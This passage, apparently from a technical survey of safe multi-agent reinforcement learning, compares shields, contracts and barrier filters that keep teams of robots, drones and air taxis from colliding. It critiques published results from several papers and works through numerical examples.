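The loss can be much larger. If ten robots wait at the doorway and at most one may enter, there are 11 safe joint actions, but a safe product set contains at most two of them. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis mention a rule under which an even number of agents must pick a given action. With two actions per agent, half of all joint actions obey this rule. Any agent with a free choice could make the number odd, so every agent's action has to be fixed in advance. If each agent's mask allowed only actions that are safe whatever its teammates do,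 it would allow no actions at all.

Barrier filters have the same geometry. In the earlier example, two robots 3 m apart that control their speeds directly had a closing-speed budget of 1 m/s:

$$a_1+a_2\le 1.$$

If each speed lies between 0 and 1 m/s, the safe pairs form a triangle with an area of 1/2. A robot that must be safe whatever the other robot's speed has to stand still, because the other might use the whole budget. Splitting the budget equally limits each robot to 0.5 m/s. The permitted pairs then form a square with an area of 1/4, half of the safe region. The split forbids the pair (1, 0), in which one robot drives at full speed while the other stands still, even though this pair uses exactly the budget and no more.

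Unequal splits lose even more area. If robot 1 receives a share $\beta$ of the budget and robot 2 the rest, the permitted area is $\beta(1-\beta)$, which is largest when the split is equal. Permitting (1, 0) requires $\beta=1$, which forbids robot 2 from moving and reduces the area to zero. The split that permits the most joint actions can therefore exclude the one the task needs.

### Joint decisions where agents meet

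One way to avoid the loss is to keep deciding jointly, but only among nearby agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use factored shields, dividing the map into blocks and giving each block a shield that checks the joint action of whichever agents are there. They did this because they could not compute a centralised shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

The difficult cases occur at the borders between shields. In a corridor of six cells, for example, one shield might cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. An agent moving from cell 4 to cell 3 passes from the second shield to the first, so both must permit the move. If another agent is staying in cell 3, the first shield blocks the move and the first agent remains in cell 4. Because this can happen, the second shield keeps all other agents out of cell 4 until the first agent has left.

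Factored shields slow agents down when they queue. When one agent follows another across a border between shields, the follower's shield has no information about whether the neighbouring shield will admit the leader, so it holds the follower back even if the cell ahead is about to become free. On four grid maps with two agents each, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues measured no collisions with factored or centralised shields, but agents with factored shields needed 4 to 17 per cent more steps to reach their targets.

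Factored shields made larger teams possible. In two simulated navigation tasks with four agents, unshielded agents had about 207 collisions over 20,000 training episodes in one task and about 14,400 in the other. With factored shields, there were no collisions in either task, though the unshielded agents earned more reward than the shielded ones in the second. Brorholt and colleagues object that the method saves much computation only if few agents ever interact, because a shield for a crowded block is as hard to compute as a centralised shield for the same number of agents.

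*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) removes the fixed borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it could reach in the next $k$ steps. At every step, an algorithm groups the agents, for example by position. Agents that come close share a merged shield, which can check their joint action, and the shield splits again when they move apart. There are too many possible shields to prepare in advance, so the algorithm computes them during operation and keeps this feasible by solving the safety game for only $k$ steps.

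In grid worlds with four agents, both factored and dynamic shields prevented all collisions, and dynamic shields also gave shorter routes and higher rewards. Xiao and colleagues then tested teams of 4, 8 and 12 simulated particles that have momentum and need time to brake. Dynamic shields and a barrier filter both kept collisions at zero, while a penalty in the reward left an average of 38 collisions in testing with 12 agents on one task. On that task, the mean reward was −129 with dynamic shields and −138 with the barrier filter, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

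Brorholt and colleagues point out that a shield that looks only $k$ steps ahead does not ensure safety for all time. The two robots from the earlier shield example show how such a shield can fail. They are 4.5 m apart and closing at 2 m/s, and the shield looks two seconds ahead. If they keep their speed for one second, they will be 2.5 m apart, too close to stop in time. Full braking would then delay the violation until the third second, which is beyond the shield's look-ahead, so the shield permits the robots to keep their speed. A look-ahead of three seconds would have been enough. In general, $k$ has to cover the longest manoeuvre the agents may need to reach a state in which they can stay safe. A large $k$ makes each computation slower, and if all the agents gather in one place, the shields merge into a single centralised one.

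Xiao and colleagues also tried the method with a learned model, a small neural network trained to predict each agent's next position. The safety rate stayed above 90 per cent but fell as the team grew from four to eight agents. Their proof assumes an accurate model, so it does not cover this case.

### Permissions fixed before deployment

All of these shields need communication whenever agents meet. The 2022 algorithm of Melcer and colleagues removes that need. Before deployment, it converts a finished centralised shield into one shield per agent. At each step, all the agents observe the same label, which summarises what matters for safety, such as their relative positions. Each agent's shield then uses the label to look up that agent's mask.

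The masks have to form a safe product set for every state of the centralised shield and every label. The algorithm builds them greedily. At the doorway it could proceed as follows:

1. It picks any safe joint action, here (0,0), so that both masks are {0}.
2. It considers letting robot 1 enter. This would add only (1,0), which is safe, so robot 1's mask becomes {0,1}.
3. It considers letting robot 2 enter. This would add (0,1) and (1,1). The second is unsafe, so robot 2's mask stays {0}.

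Robot 1 now has what Melcer and colleagues call the "right of way". If the algorithm had considered robot 2 first, robot 2 would have it. The order does not affect safety, but it determines which coordinated behaviour remains permitted, and the algorithm does not use the reward to choose the order.

Many shields have a state that depends on past events, and each agent has to track that state without seeing the others' actions. Suppose several agents each control a water valve, and water flows only some of the time when a valve is open. An agent that sees no water in another's pipe can't tell whether that valve is closed. If the shield's next state depends on whether it is, the agent no longer knows which mask applies. The algorithm therefore rejects any action that would make the next shield state ambiguous, as well as any that could lead to an unsafe combination.

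The result is safe and always leaves the team at least one joint action, provided that the environment accepts every joint action in every state. Melcer and colleagues give a counterexample in which this condition fails. Two states look identical to the agents, but one accepts only the joint action $(a_0,a_1)$ and the other only $(a_1,a_0)$. Masks that allow both pairs also allow $(a_0,a_0)$ and $(a_1,a_1)$, and masks that allow only one pair leave the team with no accepted joint action in the other state.

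In the experiments, decomposing the shield ruled out few additional joint actions on average. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions. In a grid world, the centralised shield permitted an average of 23.30 of these per shield state, and the decomposed shields permitted 22.07. In a second task, where the agents have momentum, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81. These averages include the many states in which the agents are far apart and need no restriction. The individual shields are noticeably stricter when agents are near each other, where they let at most one agent move into a contested area.

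Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither decomposed nor centralised shields consistently led to better policies. This holds for most of their comparisons, but decomposed shields gave lower returns on two of the four maps when the agents started from random positions. The mean return on the "Pentagon" map was 80.3 with decomposed shields and 88.4 with a centralised one, and on the "SUNY" map 73.1 and 78.1. Both gaps are more than twice their standard error. In the momentum task with full observation, the returns were identical.

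No agent with either kind of shield violated the rule in any test. The decomposition took less than 30 seconds for the grid world, but the centralised shield it needs as input took about five minutes for only two agents. The method removes the need for communication during operation, but it does not make shields for large teams easier to compute. Any error in the model behind the centralised shield also carries over to the decomposed shields. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their models with subtle but serious bugs before arriving at accurate ones.

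### Promises in a fixed order

Instead of a centralised shield, Brorholt and colleagues compute a separate shield for each agent in a small model that contains only the variables that agent observes. Used alone, this often fails because no local shield exists, and their example of a line of cars shows why.

Ten cars drive in a line, and the front car behaves unpredictably. Each of the other nine is an agent that observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above zero and below 200 m. Cars that collide are damaged and come to an uncontrolled halt. A car in the middle can't guarantee a safe gap to the car ahead, because the car behind might hit it and make it lose control. Even if it could see the car behind, it couldn't prevent that crash.

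The solution is to let an agent's shield assume what another agent guarantees. The rearmost car's shield needs no assumptions to keep it from hitting the car ahead. The next car's shield may then assume that nothing will hit that car from behind, and so on up the line. For agents numbered in this order, with local safety rules $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$, the shield of agent $i$ enforces $\phi_i$ and may rely only on $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_{i-1}$, so the reasoning is not circular. Brorholt and colleagues prove that if all these local shields exist, together they enforce every rule without communication.

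Local shields took far less time to compute than a centralised shield. For three cars, the computation of a centralised shield was less than 3 per cent complete after 12 hours. When the maximum gap was reduced from 200 m to 50 m, the centralised shield took 78 minutes, while the local shields for the same rule took 3 seconds. A local shield for the full 200 m took 6.5 seconds, and copying it nine times was enough for the ten-car platoon.

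Sometimes the promises have to be stricter than the team's safety rule. In a second example, ten units of a chemical plant pass liquid to one another and finally to two consumers. Under the safety rule, no tank may overflow and the last two tanks may not run dry. The ninth unit can't ensure this alone, because its outside supplier delivers too little to meet the highest possible demand. The designers therefore required every tank to stay above empty, so that each unit could rely on those upstream. The local shields took less than a second to compute, but they keep the upstream units from running dry even when that would be harmless.

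The shields also simplify learning. Because they rule out crashes from behind, each car's observations depend only on the traffic ahead. The car behind the unpredictable leader can therefore learn first. Its policy is then fixed, the next car learns to follow it, and so on down the line. Brorholt and colleagues call this cascading learning. Each agent trains under the conditions it will meet in operation, whereas agents that learn at the same time keep changing one another's surroundings. If every agent finds a unique best policy for its own cost, the policies are Pareto optimal, meaning no agent's cost can fall without another's rising. The total cost may still be higher than necessary because no agent accounts for those that train after it.

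In the ten-car platoon, the cost is the sum of the gaps between cars during a 100-second drive, so following more closely lowers it. Shielded cars that acted at random had a mean cost of 71,871, and cascading learning reduced this to as little as 26,435. A single shielded policy that controlled all the cars barely improved on random driving, probably because it had too many joint actions to explore. The lowest cost, 16,854, came from an unshielded policy trained with a penalty for unsafe states using MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm. However, its cars followed one another so closely that they risked a crash. In the chemical plant, cascading learning had the lowest cost, 172 compared with 291 for MAPPO.

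The designer has to find both the promises and their order. For the cars, both are obvious and match how human drivers reason. Some teams have no such order. For example, when two cars drive side by side on a narrow road, each can promise to stay in its lane only if the other does not swerve into it, so neither promise can come first.

### Contracts that rely on one another

Circular promises are dangerous if each proof assumes the other's conclusion. If two cars each promise to stay in their lane as long as the other does, both can leave their lanes without breaking a promise, because neither condition has been met. Adalat and colleagues allow promises to depend on one another but check them all together in a model of the whole team.

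They call a promise a local obligation and write it as a temporal formula, which can require that a condition always holds, holds at the next step, or holds until something else happens. Each formula is a safety rule, so any violation is certain after a finite number of steps. A contract consists of one obligation $\varphi_i$ for each agent. At the doorway, the contract "robot 2 always waits" constrains only robot 2, so it permits (1,0) and excludes (1,1).

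A computer certifies a contract in four steps:

1. It checks that the obligations together imply the team's safety rule.
2. It turns each obligation into a monitor, a small state machine that enters a permanent failure state once a violation has become certain.
3. It combines the model of the environment with all the monitors. A state of this product, $x=(s,q_1,\dots,q_n)$, consists of the environment's state $s$ and the state $q_i$ of each monitor.
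4. It computes the states from which suitable masks can keep every monitor out of its failure state forever, and checks that the starting state is among them.

The last step works like the backward computation for an ordinary shield, but it starts from the set $W_0$ of all product states and removes those that offer no acceptable masks:

$$W_{k+1}=\{x\in W_k:\ \text{no monitor has failed in } x,\ \text{and some } R \text{ has } \mathrm{Post}(x,\mathbf a)\subseteq W_k \text{ for all } \mathbf a\in R\}.$$

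Here $R=R^1\times\dots\times R^n$ is a non-empty product set of available actions, and $\mathrm{Post}(x,\mathbf a)$ contains every product state that joint action $\mathbf a$ might lead to. The algorithm ends with $W$, the greatest fixed point, which is the largest set that another round would leave unchanged. For each state in $W$, the algorithm selects one acceptable product set, preferring large masks, and uses $R^i$ as agent $i$'s mask.

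A single joint action is also a product set, with one action in each mask, so requiring a product set removes no more states than requiring one safe joint action. The loss occurs within each state, where the agents receive only one of the possible product sets. Which set they receive depends on the contract. For example, "robot 2 always waits" keeps (1,0), and "robot 1 always waits" keeps (0,1).

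Safety follows by induction. The team starts in $W$. If it is in $W$ at some step, any combination of permitted actions belongs to the selected product set, so every possible next state is also in $W$. The team therefore never leaves $W$, no monitor fails and all the obligations hold, so the safety rule holds as well. The circularity does no harm because the computation has already checked every combination that the masks permit against all the obligations together.

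The certification ignores the reward, so a certified contract can be safe and still perform badly. Adalat and colleagues therefore build a library of certified contracts before training and let a bandit algorithm choose among them. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs and balances trying new options against repeating good ones. Here each option is a contract, and its payoff is the team's average return over a block of five or ten training episodes. After trying each contract once, the algorithm picks the contract $\mathcal C$ with the highest value of

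$$\hat\mu_{\mathcal C}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(1+\max\{1,N\}\big)}{N_{\mathcal C}}}.$$

The first term is the contract's average payoff so far. The second is a bonus for contracts with few recent trials. Here $N_{\mathcal C}$ is the number of trials of this contract, $N$ is the number across all contracts, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Older results lose 5 per cent of their weight with every block, because the policies are still learning and a contract that did badly early on may do well later. The contract changes only between episodes, since a state that is safe under one contract may lie outside the safe region of another. Every contract in the library is certified, so safety does not depend on which one the bandit chooses.

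A further theorem guarantees that if some contract in the library permits an optimal safe policy, the best policy available under the library's contracts performs as well as that optimum. The theorem does not guarantee that the library contains such a contract or that training finds it. In the extreme case, a contract whose masks contain only the optimal actions would satisfy the theorem's condition, but writing it would require having already solved the task.

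Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments with two or three learning agents. Several rules concern coordination rather than collisions. The comparison method gives each agent an independent mask that is safe whatever its teammates do. Adalat and colleagues call this a factorised shield, but it differs from the map blocks of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues.

| Environment | Safety rule | Factorised shield exists | Contracts considered | Certified |
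|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Followers keep a safe gap | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Flatland (trains) | No train becomes deadlocked | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempt to load food | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Connector (route building) | Agents keep off reserved routes | No | 4,097 | 81 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | Empty robots make way for requested shelves | No | 1,369 | 16 |
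| Pressure Plate | The runner always has a way back until the goal is reached | No | 2 | 1 |

Pressure Plate shows most clearly why a factorised shield may not exist. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through to the goal. A holder could step off at any moment and trap the runner, and the runner can't stop it from doing so. In place of a factorised shield, the researchers gave the runner a stricter mask that kept it out of the doorways and everything beyond them. The certified contract obliges the holders to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through. Similarly, an agent in Connector can't force teammates off its reserved route, so they have to commit to keeping away.

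In the three environments where factorised shields exist, contracts led to higher rewards than those shields did, approaching the rewards of a shielded learner that controls all the agents centrally. Each result comes from only three training runs. The bandit may also have had fewer meaningful choices than there were certified contracts, because at most two of the retained contracts in each environment required anything beyond the safety rule itself.

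Certification requires a finite model that includes every outcome relevant to the obligations. The product contains the whole team's state and all the monitors, so it grows quickly with the number of agents. Brorholt and colleagues could compute shields for ten cars because each of their models covers only one agent's surroundings, whereas the platoon in the contract experiments has three cars and a top speed of 2 m/s. The search for contracts in these experiments was also limited to short formulas without the "until" operator, which could have expressed a promise such as "robot 2 waits until robot 1 is through".

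The performance theorem assumes that every agent observes the full state. The safety proof does not, but it requires each agent to be able to work out its own mask from the active contract and its own observation history. An agent doesn't need to know its teammates' masks, but it can't apply the shield if its own mask depends on something it can't observe or infer.

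## When every pair is safe but the team is not

A contract for a whole team requires a model of the whole team, which is usually too large to compute with for drones or aircraft in continuous motion. Designers therefore tend to analyse two vehicles at a time and apply the result to every pair. A team is safe if no pair ever comes too close, but pairwise analysis does not guarantee this for all pairs at once. Each analysis assumes that both vehicles can act solely to keep that pair apart, while a vehicle with two neighbours can take only one action at a time.

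Three robots on a line show the problem. Each can speed up or brake at 0.5 m/s², and they must stay 1 m apart, as in the earlier examples. The middle robot stands still. The outer two drive towards it at 1 m/s, each from 1.8 m away.

- The left and middle robots close at 1 m/s. If the left one brakes and the middle one backs away, the gap shrinks by 0.5 m and settles at 1.3 m.
- The right and middle robots are in the mirror image of this situation.
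- The outer robots are 3.6 m apart and close at 2 m/s. Full braking takes 2 m, which leaves 1.6 m.

Every pair is in its own safe set, but a violation is certain because the outer robots end up at most 1.6 m apart and the middle robot needs 1 m on each side, or 2 m in all.

A leaky corner is a state that is safe with respect to each pair of agents taken alone, but from which some violation is unavoidable. Choi and colleagues trace the term to Mitchell (2011), in *Scalable Calculation of Reach Sets and Tubes for Nonlinear Systems*. The set of states that are safe for every pair consists of the states that are safe for the team plus the leaky corners.

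Choi and colleagues show the same thing with three air taxis that can turn by at most about 6 degrees per second. Aircraft 1 flies straight ahead at 110 knots. Aircraft 2 is 1.3 km ahead of it and 0.3 km to the left, and is about to cross its path at the same speed. When these two are alone, they start close to the edge of their safe set, and their filters keep them apart. The researchers then add aircraft 3, which is 1.3 km ahead of aircraft 1 and 0.6 km to the right, and flies the other way at 60 knots. All three pairs start in their safe sets and all three aircraft try to avoid a collision, but they still come closer than the minimum distance.

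### Why the joint safe set is out of reach

A reachability analysis of the whole team would find every leaky corner, but the earlier calculation showed that the grid is already far too large with a third air taxi. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, put the practical limit of such grids at about five dimensions. The number of possible encounters also grows with the size of the team. Ten drones form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four, and if the drones differ from one another, each group needs its own analysis. Choi and colleagues describe finding the leaky corners without redoing the full analysis as an open problem.

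A neural network can approximate the joint safe set. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, 2025) trained one to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation for three robots that drive at constant speed, a system with nine state variables. Training took about seven hours on one graphics processor. To give a probabilistic guarantee, the paper simulates three million starting states, measures the error in the network's values, and shrinks the learned safe set until it is correct with a chosen confidence.

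They then compared the network's joint filter on real robots with an exact two-robot filter that each robot applied to its nearest neighbour. At the most permissive setting, the robots had 0.8 collisions per minute with the joint filter and 2.2 with the pairwise one, counting only collisions inside the region the network had trained on. Counting all collisions, the rates were 1.8 and 2.2. At more cautious settings, both filters allowed very few collisions, but robots using the joint filter reached more goals, for example 29.2 per minute against 20.6. Each figure comes from only five minutes of driving. Choi and colleagues object that a network trained in this way does not carry over to encounters between other agents.

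One safety guarantee, for exactly three vehicles, needs no joint safe set. *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (Chen, Shih and Tomlin, 2016) starts from a pairwise manoeuvre that works whatever the other vehicle does, so only one vehicle in each pair has to carry it out. With three vehicles, the first can then avoid the second, the second can avoid the third, and the third can avoid the first. The proof requires that each vehicle can still avoid its assigned neighbour when the manoeuvre begins.

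The argument doesn't extend beyond three vehicles because each vehicle can take responsibility for only one neighbour, so $n$ vehicles can cover only $n$ pairs. Three vehicles form three pairs, but four form six and eight form 28.

Chen and colleagues also tested the obvious alternative of having every vehicle avoid whichever neighbour is most dangerous at the moment. It failed even with three vehicles. Two of them avoided each other, although only one needed to, and no vehicle avoided the third. The most dangerous pair then changed, so the vehicles switched which neighbour they were avoiding, and they drew closer with each switch until they were less than the minimum distance apart. In a test with eight vehicles, two ended up alternating between avoiding each other and turning back towards their targets, and flew further and further from those targets.

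With the assigned roles, every three-vehicle team in 200 random simulations reached its targets safely. Larger teams had no guarantee, but they also did much better with these roles than with the alternative. *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (2021) extends the guarantee to any number of vehicles by dividing them into small teams.

### Filters with no solution, and teams that stop moving

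A robot's barrier filter has one constraint for each neighbour. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) distinguishes two ways the filter can fail. In a single-constraint failure, no available action satisfies one of the constraints. In a conflict, each constraint has an action that satisfies it, but no single action satisfies them all. A control barrier-value function (CBVF), which respects the actuators' limits, prevents single-constraint failures inside its safe set but does not prevent conflicts.

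With a gain of 0.5, the CBVF condition requires each outer robot and the middle one to reduce their closing speed by at least 0.85 m/s every second. An outer robot can contribute only 0.5 m/s², so the middle robot has to accelerate at 0.35 m/s² away from both the left robot and the right one. It can't accelerate in opposite directions at once, so the quadratic program has no solution.

With a gain of 2, the requirement drops to 0.4 m/s², which the outer robots can meet by themselves. The program now has a solution, although a violation is still certain. If the outer robots instead start 2.2 m away, they can stop safely, 1.2 m from the middle one, but with a gain of 0.5 the program still has no solution. Whether the program has a solution therefore does not prove whether the team can stay safe.

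When the program has no solution, the robot still has to act, so the filter in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions* allows constraint violations but penalises their squares heavily. In *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020), Wang, Leung and Pavone have a robot look for actions that suit every dangerous neighbour at once. This strictly guarantees that the robot's situation does not become less safe, but only while such actions exist.

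The way robots divide the required braking can also make the program infeasible. Suppose the outer robots are 2.2 m from the middle one and the gain is 1. Each outer robot and the middle one must then reduce their closing speed by 0.3 m/s every second. If each robot in a pair is responsible for half of that reduction, the middle robot has to accelerate at 0.15 m/s² in opposite directions at once, which is impossible. If the outer robots are responsible for all of it, the middle robot can stand still and the conflict disappears.

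In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) compute the best division of responsibility with a linear program that maximises the smallest margin any robot has left. They simulated 160 tasks for mixed fleets of 6 to 12 vehicles that can accelerate only along their heading. Some vehicle had no valid action in 51.0 per cent of the control steps with equal shares and 6.2 per cent with optimised shares, compared with 5.6 per cent for a fully central filter. Optimising the shares also reduced the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24. The vehicles choose their own actions, but a computer that knows the whole team's state has to recalculate the shares at every step.

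Sah and Keshavan also analysed 52 infeasible programs to find the pairs responsible. They needed to identify only 1.4 pairs per program on average, so in most cases a single pair's constraint required more than its two vehicles could deliver. Relaxing the constraint for the pair their method identified restored a solution in 94 per cent of cases. Relaxing it for the closest pair, or the pair with the lowest barrier value, did so in only 4 to 6 per cent.

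The team can get stuck even when the program has a solution. If the outer robots stop 1 m from the middle one and their goals lie on its far side, the filter keeps all the robots safe but none of them moves. *FORMULA* (2026), a method for robots in formation, describes such stalls in narrow passages and responds by shifting the robots' target positions, leaving the filter unchanged. Getting stuck is worse for vehicles that cannot stop. In some of the trials by Kim and colleagues, such vehicles eventually collided when they could make no progress.

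*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) lets the designer specify how readily each robot gives way to each other robot, and proves conditions under which no deadlock exists. The safety filter may relax the barrier condition by a bounded amount, and a larger safety margin compensates for this. Because the robots have limited braking, some relaxation remains however heavily the filter penalises it.

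Pairwise checks are enough if no robot depends on another's help. In *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), each agent reserves its own safe set, and no two reserved sets may overlap. An agent may adopt a new set only if that set does not overlap any set the others keep or adopt at the same moment; otherwise it keeps its old one. Sets that start separate therefore stay separate. On the line, this would stop an outer robot from coming within 2 m of the middle one at full speed, since it needs 1 m to brake and 1 m of clearance. The method is less permissive because robots can't rely on one another to make room.

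### At most one dangerous neighbour

Choi and colleagues train the team to satisfy a simple condition that keeps an agent out of the leaky corners, without computing the corners themselves. The condition uses two value functions for a pair of agents $i$ and $j$ with relative state $s^{(ij)}$. The first, $V(s^{(ij)})$, is the reachability value function described earlier. Here it is the smallest distance there will ever be between the two agents if both do their best to stay apart.

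The second assumes that agent $i$ does its best and agent $j$ does its worst:

$$V_{\text{worst}}\big(s^{(ij)}\big)=\Big[\min_{a^{(j)}}\ \max_{a^{(i)}}\Big]\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \mathrm{dist}\big(s^{(ij)}(t)\big).$$

The brackets mean that the two agents take turns choosing, step by step. A state is safe in either sense if the value is at least $r_{\text{safety}}$, the minimum distance.

For two robots approaching each other at their top closing speed of 2 m/s, the cooperative limit is a gap of 3 m. In the worst case, one robot keeps coming at 1 m/s, and the other has to brake, reverse and reach 1 m/s in the other direction. This takes four seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 4 m. The worst-case limit is therefore 5 m, provided there is room to back away.

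Proposition 1 in their paper considers one agent $i$ and all the neighbours it can observe. It has two conditions:

1. $V(s^{(ij)})\ge r_{\text{safety}}$ for every neighbour $j$.
2. At most one neighbour has $V_{\text{worst}}(s^{(ij)})<r_{\text{safety}}$.

If both hold, agent $i$ and its neighbours can act so that every neighbour stays at least $r_{\text{safety}}$ away from agent $i$ forever.

In the proof, the one neighbour that may be inside the worst-case zone cooperates with agent $i$, and the first condition ensures that the two can stay apart. All the other neighbours are outside the zone and can stay clear of agent $i$ whatever it does, so agent $i$ only has to avoid the one inside. The middle robot on the line fails the second condition because it needs 2 m to escape from an uncooperative neighbour approaching at 1 m/s, and it has two such neighbours at 1.8 m.

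The proof does not account for which agent is escaping. $V_{\text{worst}}(s^{(ij)})$ measures whether agent $i$ can escape from agent $j$, but the result depends on whether agent $j$ can escape from agent $i$. Chen and colleagues point out that these two values can differ for the same pair.

For everyday use, Choi and colleagues replace the worst-case zone with a circle. The conflict radius is

$$r_{\text{conflict}}=\min\big\{r:\ V_{\text{worst}}(s^{(ij)})\ge r_{\text{safety}}\ \text{whenever}\ \mathrm{dist}(s^{(ij)})\ge r\big\}.$$

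Beyond this distance a neighbour is harmless at any speed and heading. For identical vehicles, this holds whichever of the two has to avoid the other. The second condition then becomes a rule that at most one neighbour may be inside the circle. This rule is stricter than the original condition because it also counts neighbours that are flying away. An agent also has to see neighbours before they enter the circle, so its observation range must exceed the conflict radius.

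For air taxis with a minimum distance of 2,200 feet (670 m), the paper gives a conflict radius of 4,600 feet (1.4 km) and an observation range of 5 km. The three aircraft in the earlier example would break the rule from the start, because both neighbours of aircraft 2 are inside its conflict radius, at 1.3 km and 0.9 km. For small Crazyflie drones, the minimum distance is 0.5 m, the conflict radius is 1.0 m and the observation range is 4 m.

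These radii are smaller than the definition requires. The drones have the same speed and braking limits as the robots on the line, so a drone meeting an uncooperative neighbour head-on at top speed needs 4.5 m, which is farther than it can see. Two drones approaching head-on at top speed from 1 m apart would break the rule in about a quarter of a second, even if both tried to avoid it. The published radius for the air taxis fits cooperative neighbours at normal speed, which may be where the number comes from. If two air taxis meet head-on at their normal speed of 110 knots, 1.4 km apart, and both turn right as sharply as they can, they pass about 670 m apart. The radius is used only to train the policy, so the pairwise filter is unaffected, but a team that respects the radius does not necessarily satisfy Proposition 1.

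The proposition also protects only agent $i$. Its neighbours may interfere with one another while avoiding it, and Choi and colleagues say that ruling this out would require analysing every combination of interactions. They leave this problem to learning.

### The three layers

The first layer is the learned policy, which builds on the InforMARL algorithm. A graph neural network processes what an agent observes about its neighbours, so the same policy works for any number of them. Neighbours within the observation range share their relative positions, speeds and goals. Each agent has to pass a series of waypoints at a given heading and speed, and earns reward for doing so.

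The policy also pays a penalty when more than one neighbour is within the conflict radius:

$$C_{\text{conflict}}=\sum_{j}\max\{0,\ r_{\text{conflict}}-d_{ij}\}\cdot\max\{0,\ -\mathbf p_{ij}\cdot\mathbf v_{ij}\}.$$

The sum covers the neighbours inside the radius, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance to neighbour $j$, $\mathbf p_{ij}$ its relative position and $\mathbf v_{ij}$ its relative velocity. The second factor is the distance times the closing speed, or zero if the neighbour is moving away. Suppose the radius is 1 m and two neighbours, at 0.8 m and 0.6 m, both approach at 0.5 m/s. The penalty is then $0.2\times0.4+0.4\times0.3=0.2$. If either neighbour leaves the circle, the penalty drops to zero because the filter can handle the one that remains.

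Unlike the usual collision penalty, this one can apply to an agent that has broken no rule, and it does not apply to a close encounter between two agents. Choi and colleagues chose it to discourage crowding without making the agents overly cautious.

The second layer chooses which neighbour the filter handles. Each agent evaluates the barrier $B=V-r_{\text{safety}}$ for every neighbour it can observe and picks the one with the lowest value.

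The third layer is a CBVF filter for that one pair. It applies the usual barrier program to the two agents' proposed actions, with $B$ as the barrier.

If two agents pick each other, they solve the same program and each carries out its own action from the solution. Their solutions match only if both agents know both proposed actions. For a neighbour that does not cooperate, the paper describes a version based on $V_{\text{worst}}$, in which the agent changes only its own action and assumes the neighbour will take the worst possible one.

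The filter enforces one constraint and ignores the others, so constraints cannot conflict and a solution always exists inside the pair's safe set. This works badly when the agents' choices don't match. If agent 1 picks agent 2 but agent 2 picks agent 3, agent 1 relies on help that agent 2 does not give. A similar rule failed with three vehicles in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The results of Sah and Keshavan also suggest caution about relying on the lowest barrier value, although a CBVF is probably a better guide than their hand-made barriers because it accounts for what the vehicles can still do. The design therefore depends on the policy to keep such encounters rare.

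Training starts without the filter or the penalty so the agents can first learn the task. Halfway through, the researchers switch on the filter with a minimum distance of zero and raise it gradually to its final value. The conflict radius grows in proportion.

### Drones in simulation and in flight

Choi and colleagues compared their method with two others on simulated Crazyflie drones. One, DG-PPO, learns a barrier during training without a model of the dynamics. The other uses an exponential CBF, a hand-designed barrier for systems controlled through acceleration, which ignores input limits. Training used four drones. There were two tests of 25 episodes each, the first with four drones at random positions and the second with eight drones that had to cross between two parallel lines in random order.

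| | Goals reached, 4 drones | Near-collisions, 4 drones | Goals reached, 8 drones | Near-collisions, 8 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG-PPO | 96% | 0.04% | 100% | 9.1% |
| Exponential CBF | 100% | 0.0% | 93% | 8.8% |
| Layered method | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

A near-collision is a recorded moment when two drones are closer than the minimum distance. All three methods handled four drones, but only the layered method handled eight. It had an advantage over DG-PPO because it used an exact model of the drones. The exponential CBF's results varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points. No near-collisions in 25 episodes is a good result, but a method that failed in one episode out of ten would still achieve it about 7 per cent of the time.

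The researchers then flew three real drones through two shared waypoints to separate landing places. The flight took 12.95 seconds with the layered method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. Both policies flew with the filter switched on, so the difference came from how well the drones had learned to stay out of one another's way. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were passing, and that drone had to come round again. The paper reports only one time for each policy, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

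### Which parts of the training helped

To separate the effects, Choi and colleagues trained nine variants of the policy and tested each in 100 episodes, with the filter active throughout. No drone broke the minimum distance unless it had started the episode too close to another. The variants therefore differ in how well they do the task and in how often an agent has several others inside its conflict radius. The results for six drones with three waypoints each, two of them shared, were:

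| Filter in training | Penalty | Waypoints reached | Travel time | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None ("safety-blind") | 2.11 | 29.18 s | 21.9% |
| No | Breach of minimum distance | 2.06 | 29.77 s | 19.7% |
| No | Conflict | 2.26 | 28.59 s | 19.7% |
| Yes, at full strength throughout | None | 2.20 | 29.11 s | 17.1% |
| Yes, gradual | None | 2.33 | 28.46 s | 16.9% |
| Yes, gradual | Breach of minimum distance | 2.27 | 28.92 s | 17.0% |
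| Yes, gradual | Leaving the CBVF safe set | 2.32 | 28.98 s | 15.8% |
| Yes, gradual | Every correction by the filter | 1.74 | 31.25 s | 6.9% |
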